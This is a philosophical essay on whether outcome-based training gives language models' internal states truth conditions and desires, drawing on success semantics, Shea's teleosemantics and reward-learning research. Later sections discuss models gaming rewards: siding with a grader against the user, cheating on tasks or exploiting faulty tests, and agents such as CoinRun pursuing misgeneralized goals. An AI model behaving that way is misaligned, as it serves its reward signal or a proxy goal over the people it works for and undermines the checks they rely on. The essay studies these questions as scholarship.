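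The strong sense accounts for collateral beliefs, and the use of probability allows for obstacles. The apple might explode when touched, but correctly representing its location still improved the person's chances of success.

A representation that guides a grasp also raises the probability of success for each part of the grasp, such as reaching towards the apple. To get a theory of content, Nanay therefore uses only the whole action that the representation immediately guides, and excludes any action that is part of a larger one whose probability of success the representation also raises. The representation's content is the condition that raises the probability of that whole action's success in the strong sense.

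Such contents are coarse. Nanay imagines a woman called Judy who wants to slap Archibald Leach, which was Cary Grant's original name. The state that guides her hand would be the same if she wanted to slap Cary Grant. Nanay accepts this, because that state represents where the face is and how it is turned, while her beliefs and earlier intentions represent who the man is.

Too many conditions raise the probability of success. González de Prado Salas illustrates this with a frog that shoots out its tongue at a flying target. To use made-up numbers, suppose that a fly is equally likely to be at any of 100 positions, half of them on the frog's right. The frog aims at a position on the right. Its tongue lands on that position 80% of the time, and 10% of the time on each of the positions just to the left and right of it, which are also in the right half. The tongue catches the fly only if it lands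 where the fly is.

| Condition | Chance of a catch if it holds | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The fly is where the frog aims | 80% | 0.2% |
| The fly is one position further right | 10% | 0.9% |
| The fly is somewhere on the right | 2% | 0% |
| The fly is where the frog aims, and nothing deflects the tongue | 100% | 0.2% |

All four conditions raise the probability of a catch, so each is a candidate for what the frog represents. Two of them put the fly in different places, so they can't both be true. Choosing the most specific location doesn't help, because each is equally specific. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most gives the last row, which brings back the obstacles. That condition also guarantees success, so appealing to probability is no improvement on the original principle.

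Nanay might say that the right content is the one that most raises the probability of success in normal circumstances, when nothing interferes. González de Prado Salas has a counterexample to this too. A frog might represent only the general region where a fly is, and tend to aim at its centre. The frog is most likely to succeed if the fly is exactly at the centre, even though it doesn't represent the fly as being exactly there.

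The reply also needs an account of which circumstances are normal, and that account can't use the content the theory is meant to explain. Perry's own view has the same gap, since he says truth leads to success only relative to a normal context, such as being on Earth. Some philosophers define the normal context as the conditions to which evolution adapted the organism. But if any definition worked, we could say that truth guarantees success in normal circumstances, and we would no longer need probabilities.

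Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, raise the different problem of how a psychologist could find out what a pragmatic representation represents. Psychologists usually learn what people perceive from what they say, but what people say expresses their beliefs, and pragmatic representations are not linguistic. If we infer the content from the action instead, it is hard to see how the content could explain the action. They also object that Nanay overlooks incorrect perceptions that happen to be useful. In a footnote, they mention a robot that can grasp a cup, and they leave open whether the robot has representations too, whether it does not really act, or whether action does not require representations.

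To use Nanay's idea and still cover ordinary beliefs, Shojaeenejad proposes starting, as Whyte did, with the whole set of beliefs behind an action. On this proposal, the truth of the set raises the probability of success whatever else the agent represents. This deals with collateral beliefs, because they are all in the set. But the frog's problem seems to remain, since many different conditions could also raise the probability of success for a set of beliefs.

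### What it would take to pin a belief down

On this theory, an agent needs both varied goals and different kinds of action for its beliefs to have definite contents. Someone who wants to eat the cookies, count them or move them to a tin has to open the cupboard each time. A locked door would defeat all three goals, so these actions can't separate the content "the cookies are in the cupboard" from "the cookies are in the cupboard and the door opens". Phoning a flatmate to say where the cookies are, or walking past the cookies in a shop because there are some at home, can separate them, because a locked door interferes with neither action.

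Different actions help only if they can fail for different reasons. If all the person's plans depended on the same phone, a flat battery would affect every one, and the phone's working could still be part of the belief's content. Each such condition can be excluded from the content only if the agent is disposed to act on the belief in some way that would succeed even if the condition failed.

Most adults probably meet this standard for locks, batteries and rotten pasta, though not for gravity or the wizard's spell. The contents of their beliefs would then be definite enough to settle most questions anyone is likely to ask. If an animal uses a representation only to fetch food, the content of that representation is less definite. "There is food there" and "there is food there that I can get at" both fit everything the animal does, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

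Whyte's version of the theory depends on what a belief would lead to, so the agent need never have come across a locked door. A theory that used only the record of past successes could tell the two contents apart only if the door had sometimes been locked while the agent did something that worked anyway. If the door had always been unlocked, the record would fit both contents, however often the agent had succeeded and however varied its actions were. The same would be true of a program whose test suite always ran in the same obstacle-free environment.

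## Why outcome rewards might settle what text prediction leaves open

The case for thinking that outcome rewards change what a model's states are about has four premises:

1. What an internal state is about depends on what counts as success for the behaviour it produces.
2. What counts as success depends on the training that established the behaviour.
3. Text prediction reinforces an answer for being likely to come next, whether or not it is true.
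4. Outcome rewards reinforce an answer for its result, such as being correct.

If all four are true, outcome rewards can give internal states truth conditions that text prediction does not give them.

Success semantics and several related theories support premise 1. Premise 2 comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, not from success semantics. His theory explains success in terms of how a behaviour became established.

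### If Poland moved its capital

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses a question about Poland to illustrate the difference between likely answers and true ones. The example builds on an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who told language models that the capital of France is Paris and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector (a list of numbers) to their internal state, which changed their answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when a model was about to output "China" produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only made the right city more likely.

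The vector might stand for the relation between a country and its capital. It might also stand for a pattern in text, since "Warsaw" often turns up near "Poland" and "capital".

Now suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" too. That answer now fails if the model's task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if the task is to predict the next word, because most people's writing has not changed.

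### How training sets a standard of success

To decide which task the model is performing, Williams uses Shea's idea of a stabilising process, a process that preserves a behaviour because of its results. Shea describes three:

- Natural selection preserves a tendency to find food, because animals without it leave fewer descendants.
- An individual animal that finds food survives, and so its tendency to find food survives with it.
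- Learning from feedback strengthens whatever the animal did before a good result.

An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour in the past. For example, frogs snap at small black things that fly past. They have kept this habit because these were usually flies, which are nutritious. A frog that catches a small black pellet has therefore failed, even though it caught the sort of thing it snaps at.

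For a language model, the stabilising process is training. Williams contrasts text prediction, which reinforces a falsehood if it is likely to appear in the text, with human feedback, in which raters prefer honest and helpful answers. With human feedback, the truth of an answer is part of why training reinforces it, so a model trained this way fails when it says "Warsaw" after the move. The argument for outcome rewards applies the same reasoning to verifiers.

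This gives a standard of success for whole answers, but not yet a truth condition for any internal state. As Williams points out, a base model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For instance, to continue a passage by someone who knows little geography, it might start from the right capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Another base model might predict the text equally well using only associations between words.

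Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. The most common word pairs do not always match the real capitals, since "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" and "Nigeria" with "Lagos". Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the word pairs more closely. They would then see which change does more to make a base model's predictions probable, or to make the answers of a model trained on feedback true.

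Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They shifted two models' internal states away from a city's correct latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at identifying its country. But these were base models, so on Williams's view the right measure was probability, not truth. The experiment also did not compare this with the effect of changing word associations.

### Which rewards would follow the move

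One test of a training procedure is whether it would stop rewarding "Warsaw" if Poland's capital moved and everything else stayed the same for a while. Human feedback does badly on this test. If most people haven't heard about the move, most raters won't have either, and they will keep preferring "Warsaw".

| What the procedure compares the answer with | Does "Warsaw" still score well just after the move? | What would change the score |
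|---|---|---|
| Text that people have written | Yes | New text and further training |
| The preferences of raters who have not heard the news | Yes | Raters hearing the news |
| A stored answer key | Yes | Someone editing the key |
| A saved copy of the web | Yes | A new copy that reports the move |
| The live web | Probably, while most sites are out of date | Sites catching up |
| The law in force at the time of the attempt | No | Nothing further |

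A language model that grades answers against a reference has the same problem as an answer key, because someone has to update the reference. Some unit tests have this problem too. A test that expects a function to return "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland is an answer key written as code, but a test that checks whether a sorting function puts numbers in order contains no fact about the world that could go out of date.

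The last row of the table does best because a country's capital is largely a matter of law, so a program that reads the current law comes very close to checking the fact itself. For most other facts, a verifier has to rely on a record or a measurement, and we can ask the same question about a case in which the record is wrong.

After a passage by someone who knows little geography, the most likely name for Australia's capital may be "Sydney". Text prediction rewards that answer, but an accurate answer key never does. Even training on a stored key can therefore distinguish "the capital" from "the name likely to come next", though not from "the city listed in the key".

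A defender of answer keys might say that this second distinction doesn't matter, but then premise 3 would presumably no longer separate the two kinds of training. On this defense, the fact that Warsaw was the capital of Poland explains the reward because it is why someone put "Warsaw" in the key, just as the fact that the black things were flies explains the frog's habit. But people also wrote "Warsaw" in books and on web pages because it was the capital, so the same fact can presumably explain a successful prediction by way of a web page.

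I think the example of Sydney gives the defender a better reply. Text prediction reinforces an error wherever the text is likely to contain it, but an answer key reinforces an error only if the key's author made a mistake. So the difference is a matter of degree, and it depends on how closely the rewards follow the facts.

### Looking forward and looking back

Success semantics and Shea's theory both explain content by success. Success semantics explains it by what would make an agent's actions succeed, whether or not the agent has ever performed them, while Shea's theory explains it by the past results that established the behaviour.

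The argument for outcome rewards can use either theory for premise 1, but it needs Shea's for premise 2. Suppose a model wanted to tell people the truth about capitals. According to success semantics, its answer "Warsaw" would fail after the move, however it had acquired that desire. Outcome training would matter only as a way to produce the right dispositions, and any other way of producing them would do just as well.

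To see how much the theories differ, suppose developers train one model with rewards from a program that reads the current law, then train a second, by text prediction alone, to reproduce the first model's answers. If the copying works perfectly, both models give the same answer to any question. Poland then moves its capital, and both models still give "Warsaw" as the answer.

On Shea's theory, the original has failed, because training established its answers by rewarding it for naming the capital. The copy seems to have succeeded, because training established its answers by rewarding it for matching the original, and the original would output "Warsaw". On success semantics, because the two models are disposed to act in the same ways, their beliefs can't differ in this way unless their desires also differ.

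Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss a similar pair of models. They hold that an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. In their example, one model is trained on text prediction and then on people's preferences. The other is trained only on text prediction but, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with the same weights. They conclude that the second model has only whatever content text prediction can provide, so its states lack any content that the same states in the first model owe to the later training.

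Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one, and conclude that its states represent nothing. This is a version of Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks it would acquire some by learning from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise expect that even brief training would start to give the untrained model's states content.

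On this view, the copy could catch up with the original by training for a while with the same verifier. But GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds, so if the copy always answered correctly, its weights would not change. It would then be unclear whether, on Shea's theory, a reward can stabilise a behaviour that it never changed but would have corrected if the answers had been wrong.

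The copy also differs from the lucky model, because its match with the original is no coincidence. If Kraków had been the capital when the original was in training, both models would now output "Kraków". The developers might even have used the verifier to discard wrong answers before training the copy, in which case correctness would have helped select what it learned. These seem good reasons to attribute some of the original's content to the copy. But if such indirect influence is enough, there is a similar case for attributing content to a base model, since the facts also influenced the people who wrote its training text.

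*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids the problem by setting training history aside. It proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a part's function is to make its contribution to that, even if nobody knows what the part does. Roman concrete resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures, and the paper argues that forming these structures was the minerals' function even though no Roman knew about them. Likewise, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its only training was text prediction.

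The original and the copy would then have the same content if people used both to find out facts, and a base model used that way might have it too. This view suits researchers who study a model's internal states, because they usually want to explain how well it does its current job. But it also means the content can change while the model stays the same. If a linguist used the copy to study what people tend to write about Poland, "Warsaw" would count as a success again. The view therefore doesn't give Coelho Mollo and Millière the meaning independent of human interpreters that they are looking for.

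### Whether text prediction leaves anything open

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate desert islands message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It can use the word "coconut" in the right places, but it has never come across a coconut, so it seems not to mean anything by the word.

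Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen disagree with this way of describing text. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they argue that a language model's inputs are words with a history of people using them to refer to things, not bare strings of symbols. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano never met him, but they refer to him because their use of the name traces back to him through other people's use of it. They don't need to know much about him either. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* repeats Saul Kripke's example of someone who can refer to Einstein even though their only belief about him, that he invented the atomic bomb, is false. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training data in a similar way.

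If so, even without training on rewards, a base model's sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" is about Poland and Warsaw, and it would become false if the capital moved. But this does not show that the model would then have a false belief. Someone who copied out the same sentence in a language they can't read would also write something false without believing it. Rhee similarly objects that a chain of past uses does not explain what inside the model lets the inherited reference guide its behaviour. Inherited reference can therefore settle what the words are about and still leave open what the internal states are about.

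Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that text prediction can sometimes give internal states content too. Their first condition, that the states carry information about the world, is fairly easy to meet. People who write about the world are in contact with it, so their text carries information about it. People also depend on indirect links like this. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, similarly holds that text gives models an indirect causal connection to the world, and that such connections come in degrees.

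The second condition is that training selected the states for carrying this information. The argument is that there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict many descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them. The main example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed one of these states to flip a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

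The Othello result is good evidence that text prediction can produce states that track more than which moves tend to follow which. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. Most text doesn't fix the facts in this way. Poland's capital, for example, could change while people went on writing "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière expect text prediction to produce such states only in limited domains, and their main argument relies on later training that rewards factual accuracy.

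The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to that main case on the grounds that text prediction already gives models most of their impressive abilities, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure afterwards determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since quite simple animals have states with content and a system could do impressive things without having any. Outcome training is also harder to dismiss as marginal now that most open reasoning models depend on it.

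### Models as maps of appropriate text

Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that even a language model's accurate answers are not representations of the world. Ruyant likens a language model to a map or a scientific model, which people use to draw conclusions about something else. What a map represents depends on norms for its use. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and their intentions don't turn it into a map of Brussels. According to Ruyant, the norms for a language model come mainly from its makers, and the model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production. On this view, someone who talks to a chatbot is using it to imagine how a conversation of the appropriate kind would go.

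Ruyant gives three reasons to think that the model represents language and not the world. The first is that many tokens are not meaningful units. For example, some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which don't stand for anything in the world. This reason seems weak, because the letters in a written sentence don't stand for anything either, and the sentence can still describe the world.

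Another reason is that the makers call these systems language models. The name may show what the makers had in mind, but it is weak evidence about a system they have since trained for other purposes.

Ruyant's remaining reason is that the models learn from texts and not from direct data about the world. Outcome rewards are relevant here because a verifier can respond to something other than what people write, such as whether a program runs or a file has moved, though one that reads the current law still relies on text. Ruyant would probably not be persuaded, since the paper extends its conclusion to AlphaGo, which learned partly by winning and losing games of Go, and describes it as a model of Go games and not as a player.

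The implications of Ruyant's view for the Warsaw case are also less clear than they first seem. The constraints that define appropriate text are factual as well as linguistic and moral. If the makers' norm is that answers about capitals should be true, "Warsaw" stops being appropriate on the day the capital moves, even if people keep writing it. Ruyant nevertheless denies that tracking the truth is one of a language model's functions. That is hard to maintain for a model whose makers have rewarded it for correct answers, unless the norm is only that its answers should look correct.

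Even if Ruyant is right about what a language model represents to its users, the internal states that produce its answers might represent something else. A visitor can learn from a thermostat's dial how warm the owner likes the house, while the metal strip inside responds to the temperature of the room. Success semantics applies to states that guide a system's own actions, and it requires those actions to have goals.

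## Whether a training reward can do the work of a desire

An action succeeds or fails only relative to a goal, so success semantics can't give a belief a truth condition until something settles what the agent wants. Behaviour alone doesn't settle it. Suppose an animal turns left at a fork. It may want food and believe there is food on the left, or it may want an electric shock and believe there is a shock on the left. Both pairs of states would cause the same turn, but the turn would succeed under different conditions. Watching the animal longer may not help. If it starts turning right whenever a bell rings, it may take the bell as a sign of either food or a shock on the right.

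Beliefs and desires trade off in the same way when they come in degrees. Suppose an agent chooses the side with the higher value, where

value of a side = probability of food there × how much the agent wants food there

One agent thinks the food is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2, and wants food equally on either side, with a strength of 1. Multiplying probability by strength gives values of 0.8 for the left and 0.2 for the right. Another agent gives each side a probability of 0.5 but prefers food on the left, with strengths of 1.6 for the left and 0.4 for the right. Its values are also 0.8 and 0.2, so the two agents make the same choice. Any change in the probabilities can cancel a change in the strengths of desire.

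Still, nobody thinks hungry animals are looking for electric shocks, presumably because of what happens after the turn. An animal that finds food eats, loses interest, and goes the same way the next time it is hungry, while an animal that gets a shock jumps back and avoids the place. In 1991 Whyte built a theory of desire on the two effects of finding food, the loss of interest and the repeated behaviour.

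### What ends a desire and strengthens a habit

As Shojaeenejad explains it, Whyte holds that a desire is for whatever would both end it and reinforce the actions that led to it. The first condition comes from Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire goes away when people get what they want. Whyte adds reinforcement because other things can also end a desire, as when a disgusting video ends someone's desire to eat. If a hungry person orders from an all-night restaurant, the meal ends the desire and makes them more likely to order there the next time they are hungry late at night. The video has no such effect on what they do when hungry, so the desire was for food. The reinforcement doesn't have to happen, as long as it would if the person got the food.

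Whyte offers this account only for what he calls basic desires, such as the desire for cherries. The account rules out the shock without mentioning beliefs. Success semantics needs an account of desires that doesn't mention beliefs if it is to explain beliefs in terms of desires.

But suppose someone wants real cherries and eats imitation ones that taste the same. The imitations end the desire and strengthen the habit, even though the person hasn't got what they wanted. Whyte replies that a desire is for whatever would still have both effects no matter how much the person's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without first knowing what the person wants. We could define improvement as becoming able to tell more things apart, but Shojaeenejad points out that telling microscopic events apart has nothing to do with wanting cherries,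 and that sharper senses might change what the person wants.

He proposes starting instead with desires for experiences, such as a cherry-like taste. An imitation cherry does satisfy that desire. This is an uncertain starting point for language models, since it is an open question whether they have experiences.

### Chandler's clauses and a trained model

Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, states the theory more formally. An outcome G is the fulfilment condition of a desire D if and only if

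1. D leads to some action A, which brings about G, and G in turn puts an end to D, and
2. D's ending makes D more likely to cause A in the future.

His example is someone who wants chocolate and goes to the fridge. We can compare this person with the model that learned to add up the primes below 20.

| Part of the theory | Person who wants chocolate | Model during training | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
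| D causes A | The desire leads to a trip to the fridge | Some internal state helps to produce the answer 77 | The same |
| A causes G | The trip gets the person some chocolate | The answer matches the key and earns the reward | The user gets the right answer, usually with no reward |
| G causes D to end | Eating chocolate ends the desire | Nothing obvious | Nothing obvious |
| D's ending makes A more likely next time | The person goes to the fridge more readily | The reward makes the answer more probable, though no desire has ended | The weights stay the same |

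The model's stopping doesn't show that the desire has ended. The model stops before the verifier runs, so the reward can't be what stopped it, and it stops after wrong answers too. The next attempt starts with the same problem and the same weights, except for whatever the update has changed.

A coding agent that runs tests during an attempt is a better case. It keeps editing when it gets error messages and finishes when a message reports that all the tests have passed. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* describes a view on which a desire to eat is satisfied if it ends in the normal way, when food triggers the mechanisms of satiation. Finishing after the tests pass is a little like that, but a false message would also make the agent finish. In Whyte's theory, a single event both ends the activity and strengthens the habit behind it, whereas the agent's message only ends the work, and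 the reward that strengthens the habit comes later from another source.

The model does better on reinforcement, at least during training. Strictly speaking, it doesn't meet the second clause, because the reward makes the answer more probable, not the end of a desire. But it seems the theory could drop that requirement. In GRPO, a correct answer isn't reinforced if all eight attempts are correct, but Whyte can say that it would have been reinforced if the others had failed.

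Once the model is in use, though, its weights normally stay fixed, so no outcome would reinforce anything. Whyte's theory implies that any desire the model had disappears when training stops. This may be a fault in the theory, since someone who woke up unable to form new habits would presumably still want breakfast. On Fred Dretske's theory, which Shojaeenejad contrasts with Whyte's, desires depend on the reinforcement that actually took place, so a finished model could keep them. But like Shea's theory of success, Dretske's theory implies that an exact duplicate with no history of learning would lack them.

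Many desires are not basic. Fulfilling a desire to be cremated can't end the desire and reinforce a habit, because the person is already dead. Whyte therefore extends the theory in stages. Basic desires fix the truth conditions of the beliefs they combine with, and those beliefs then fix the fulfilment conditions of other desires. A non-basic desire is for whatever the actions it causes are guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true.

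Chandler argues that the extension can't work. If the beliefs combine only with basic desires, they have no connection to other desires and can't help explain them. If they combine with other desires too, the basic desires aren't enough to fix the beliefs' truth conditions, which depend on *every* desire the beliefs could combine with. He also doubts the rule for the other desires, because true beliefs may guarantee many results the person doesn't care about, such as worn shoes after a successful walk to the bakery.

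Chandler's main objection seems to defeat a procedure that goes strictly in stages. It is less of a problem if we solve for all the beliefs and desires together and use the basic desires to narrow down the solutions. The equations xy = 6, xz = 10 and yz = 15 have two solutions, but learning that x is positive excludes (−2, −3, −5). A trained model would therefore still need some desires with settled fulfilment conditions, but it might need only a few.

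### Desire as a source of learning

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have a theory that keeps the reinforcement and drops the ending. According to Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, they hold that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In people, the brain's reward system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected:

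learning signal = reward received − reward expected

Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile produces a positive learning signal, then Juan wanted the smile, or something it stood for, such as his partner's approval.

This looks promising for outcome training, where the advantage also compares a score with a baseline. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), on this theory an organism desires something only if it uses its own representations of that thing to drive the learning. Juan's brain registers the smile and produces the signal. In outcome training, the verifier registers the correct answer and code outside the model calculates the update, so the model need not represent that it got the answer right.

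The model, the verifier and the update rule may together form one system that desires correct answers. But developers normally release the model without the other two, so on this theory the model people use lacks what gave the whole system that desire.

Pober changes the theory so that desires depend on expected reward. He describes Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that she had wanted frog legs all along, or had wanted something else that frog legs turned out to provide. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that she started to want them after she tasted them. His main argument is that a desire has to move someone to act before they get what they want, and the reward comes too late to do that. In an experiment he discusses, monkeys got juice for pressing a lever when a light blinked. At first the learning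 signal came with the juice, but once the monkeys had learned the task it came with the light.

The nearest thing in reinforcement learning is the critic, a second component that some algorithms train to estimate reward. GRPO has no critic. When an algorithm does use one, it usually serves to help train the policy, which can then act without it. So the critic's estimate doesn't normally move the finished system to act, which Pober's argument requires it to do.

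A finished model would more easily count as having desires under the most widely held theory of desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, which doesn't require any learning or reinforcement. But the theory defines desire in terms of belief, so on its own it can't give success semantics an independent starting point. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on artificial agency, has argued that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. If he is right, a trained model may well have goals, but we still have to find out which ones.

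### The score or the result

The model's goal might be the reward signal, the number that the verifier returns. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is unlikely. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward over the completed task when it can have only one. For example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

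Turner imagines a person who trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which were about recognising, picking up and carrying trash. The system might later work out what the button does, but training hasn't reinforced any thoughts about getting the button pressed, so it has no particular reason to press the button itself. Turner adds that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and people mostly pursue other things.

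One commenter on the essay objected that if a system understands its situation well, reasoning about what will be rewarded should earn more reward than reasoning about what completes the task, so training would tend to select for it. This depends on how often the rewarded action during training differs from the one that completes the task. Turner restricts his argument to policy-gradient methods and says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. Training now usually starts that way, which weakens his argument. The trash collector starts with no thoughts about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about them could be reinforced from the first attempt.

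OpenAI's alignment blog describes a more direct test. Researchers train a model on made-up documents about two ways of writing Python code, list comprehensions and for-loops. The documents say that the graders used in training reward list comprehensions, but that there is also a preference for for-loops, which comes from the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation, depending on the version. A program can't follow both preferences, so the model has to choose. Without the second preference, a model might write list comprehensions only because it had just read so much about them.

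A model that sided with the grader against the user would be using what it had read about the grader to decide what to do. This would be much better evidence of a goal involving reward than a high training score would be. But it wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might want to write good code and believe that the grader is the best guide to what good code looks like, in which case the trade-off between belief and desire would come back.

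Cheating on a task is even weaker evidence. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two uses of the term, one for exploiting a faulty reward during training and the other for cheating on a task set in the prompt. A model in use may exploit a faulty test even though no reward depends on it.

Turner's essay also gives a reason to doubt that the goal is the result the reward signal measures, such as a correct answer. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place is the only red thing around. Training then selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching that place. In the primes problem, the same update reinforces giving the correct sum, giving the number in the answer key and giving whatever earns a 1. These are like the real and the imitation cherries, and reinforcement alone doesn't distinguish them.

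### The coin at the end of the level

A policy may also learn a goal that is neither the reward nor the result. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

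*CoinRun (2023)* repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. This agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. An agent running to the right will often hit a coin in its way. The paper suggests that the difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

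Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to move right rather than to get the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Success semantics allows another description, on which the agent wants the coin and falsely believes that it is further to the right. The agent would have to keep this belief even while running past the coin, which is visible on the screen. That isn't absurd, since Langosco and colleagues say that an agent trained with a fixed coin might not recognise one in a new position. The run succeeds only on the first description, because moving right is then what the agent wants.

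Their formal method for identifying goals doesn't settle this either. It compares how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were a device with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and about 0.07 for a path that simply got stuck. To find out which goal R the agent has, one then uses Bayes' rule:

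P(R | movements) ∝ P(movements | R) × P(R)

The first factor on the right depends on how an agent with goal R would move. The method gets a definite answer about desires by assuming that such an agent knows where to find what it wants. Under that assumption, an agent that wants the coin but is wrong about its position will look like one that wants something else.

The researchers also examined the agent's critic, which estimates expected reward. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave the highest value to touching the wall, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The game had not rewarded the agent for touching the wall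 or for going right, yet it wanted to be at the wall if desires are states of expected reward, and to go right if they are dispositions to act.

Another of their experiments shows how a means can become something like an end. An agent needed keys to open chests and scored only for opening them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

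These were small networks that learned from pixels, and their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of a current language model. But changing the training levels helped. The agent became much better at going for the coin when only 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Moving the coin worked because the reward moved with it. If an answer key contains mistakes, the model is rewarded for matching them, so more varied problems can't by themselves teach it to prefer the correct answer to the one in the key.

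### Instructions as goals

Suppose a user is writing a quiz and asks a model for a plausible wrong answer to the primes problem. The model gives 78. If its goal is to give the answer that the reward counted as correct, it has failed. If its goal is to get reward, no answer could succeed, because no verifier is running. But it seems most natural to say that it has succeeded, because it did what the prompt asked.

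Instructions also change from one conversation to the next, and success semantics needs a variety of desires. For example, a model may have an internal state that might be the belief that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The model outputs "Warsaw" when asked for the capital, "Kraków" when asked for a Polish city that is *not* the capital, and an address in Warsaw when asked where to send a letter to the Polish parliament. The same state contributes to a different answer under each instruction, and all three answers would fail if Poland moved its capital and parliament to Kraków.

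An instruction is not obviously a desire, though. It is text that stays in the model's input after the model has carried it out, whereas Whyte requires a desire to end once it is fulfilled. A waiter who brings soup to one table and fish to another may only want to bring people what they ordered, and have different beliefs about what that is. A model might likewise have one standing goal, to follow its instructions, and changing beliefs about what that involves. This would be only a small problem for the theory, since varied collateral beliefs can also help to identify a belief's truth condition. But the standing goal would then need a definite fulfilment condition, and training would have reinforced both "follow the instructions" and "do what the verifier accepts".

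These goals may belong to the user rather than to the model. A shopkeeper and a student can use the same calculator for purposes of their own, and it does the same sum for both. An instruction, however, changes what a language model does with its internal states. That is close to what success semantics requires, which is that a belief and a desire combine to cause an action. The conditions under which an instruction is fulfilled still come mostly from what its words mean to the people who use them. This isn't circular, since those meanings don't depend on the model's beliefs, but it reduces the part that outcome rewards play. Developers can also teach a model to follow instructions with written examples or human feedback, and that model would have the same variety of goals.

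Even a clear instruction leaves some room for the trade-off. A model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital may take "capital" to mean the seat of government and believe that Warsaw is Poland's. Or it may take "capital" to mean the largest city and believe that Warsaw is that. Warsaw is both, so rewarding this answer doesn't separate the two meanings. Australia's largest city is Sydney, so rewarding only "Canberra" when the question is about Australia does separate them, much as placing the coins randomly separated getting the coin from running to the end of the level.

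## Which simple agents have beliefs, from animals to game-playing programs

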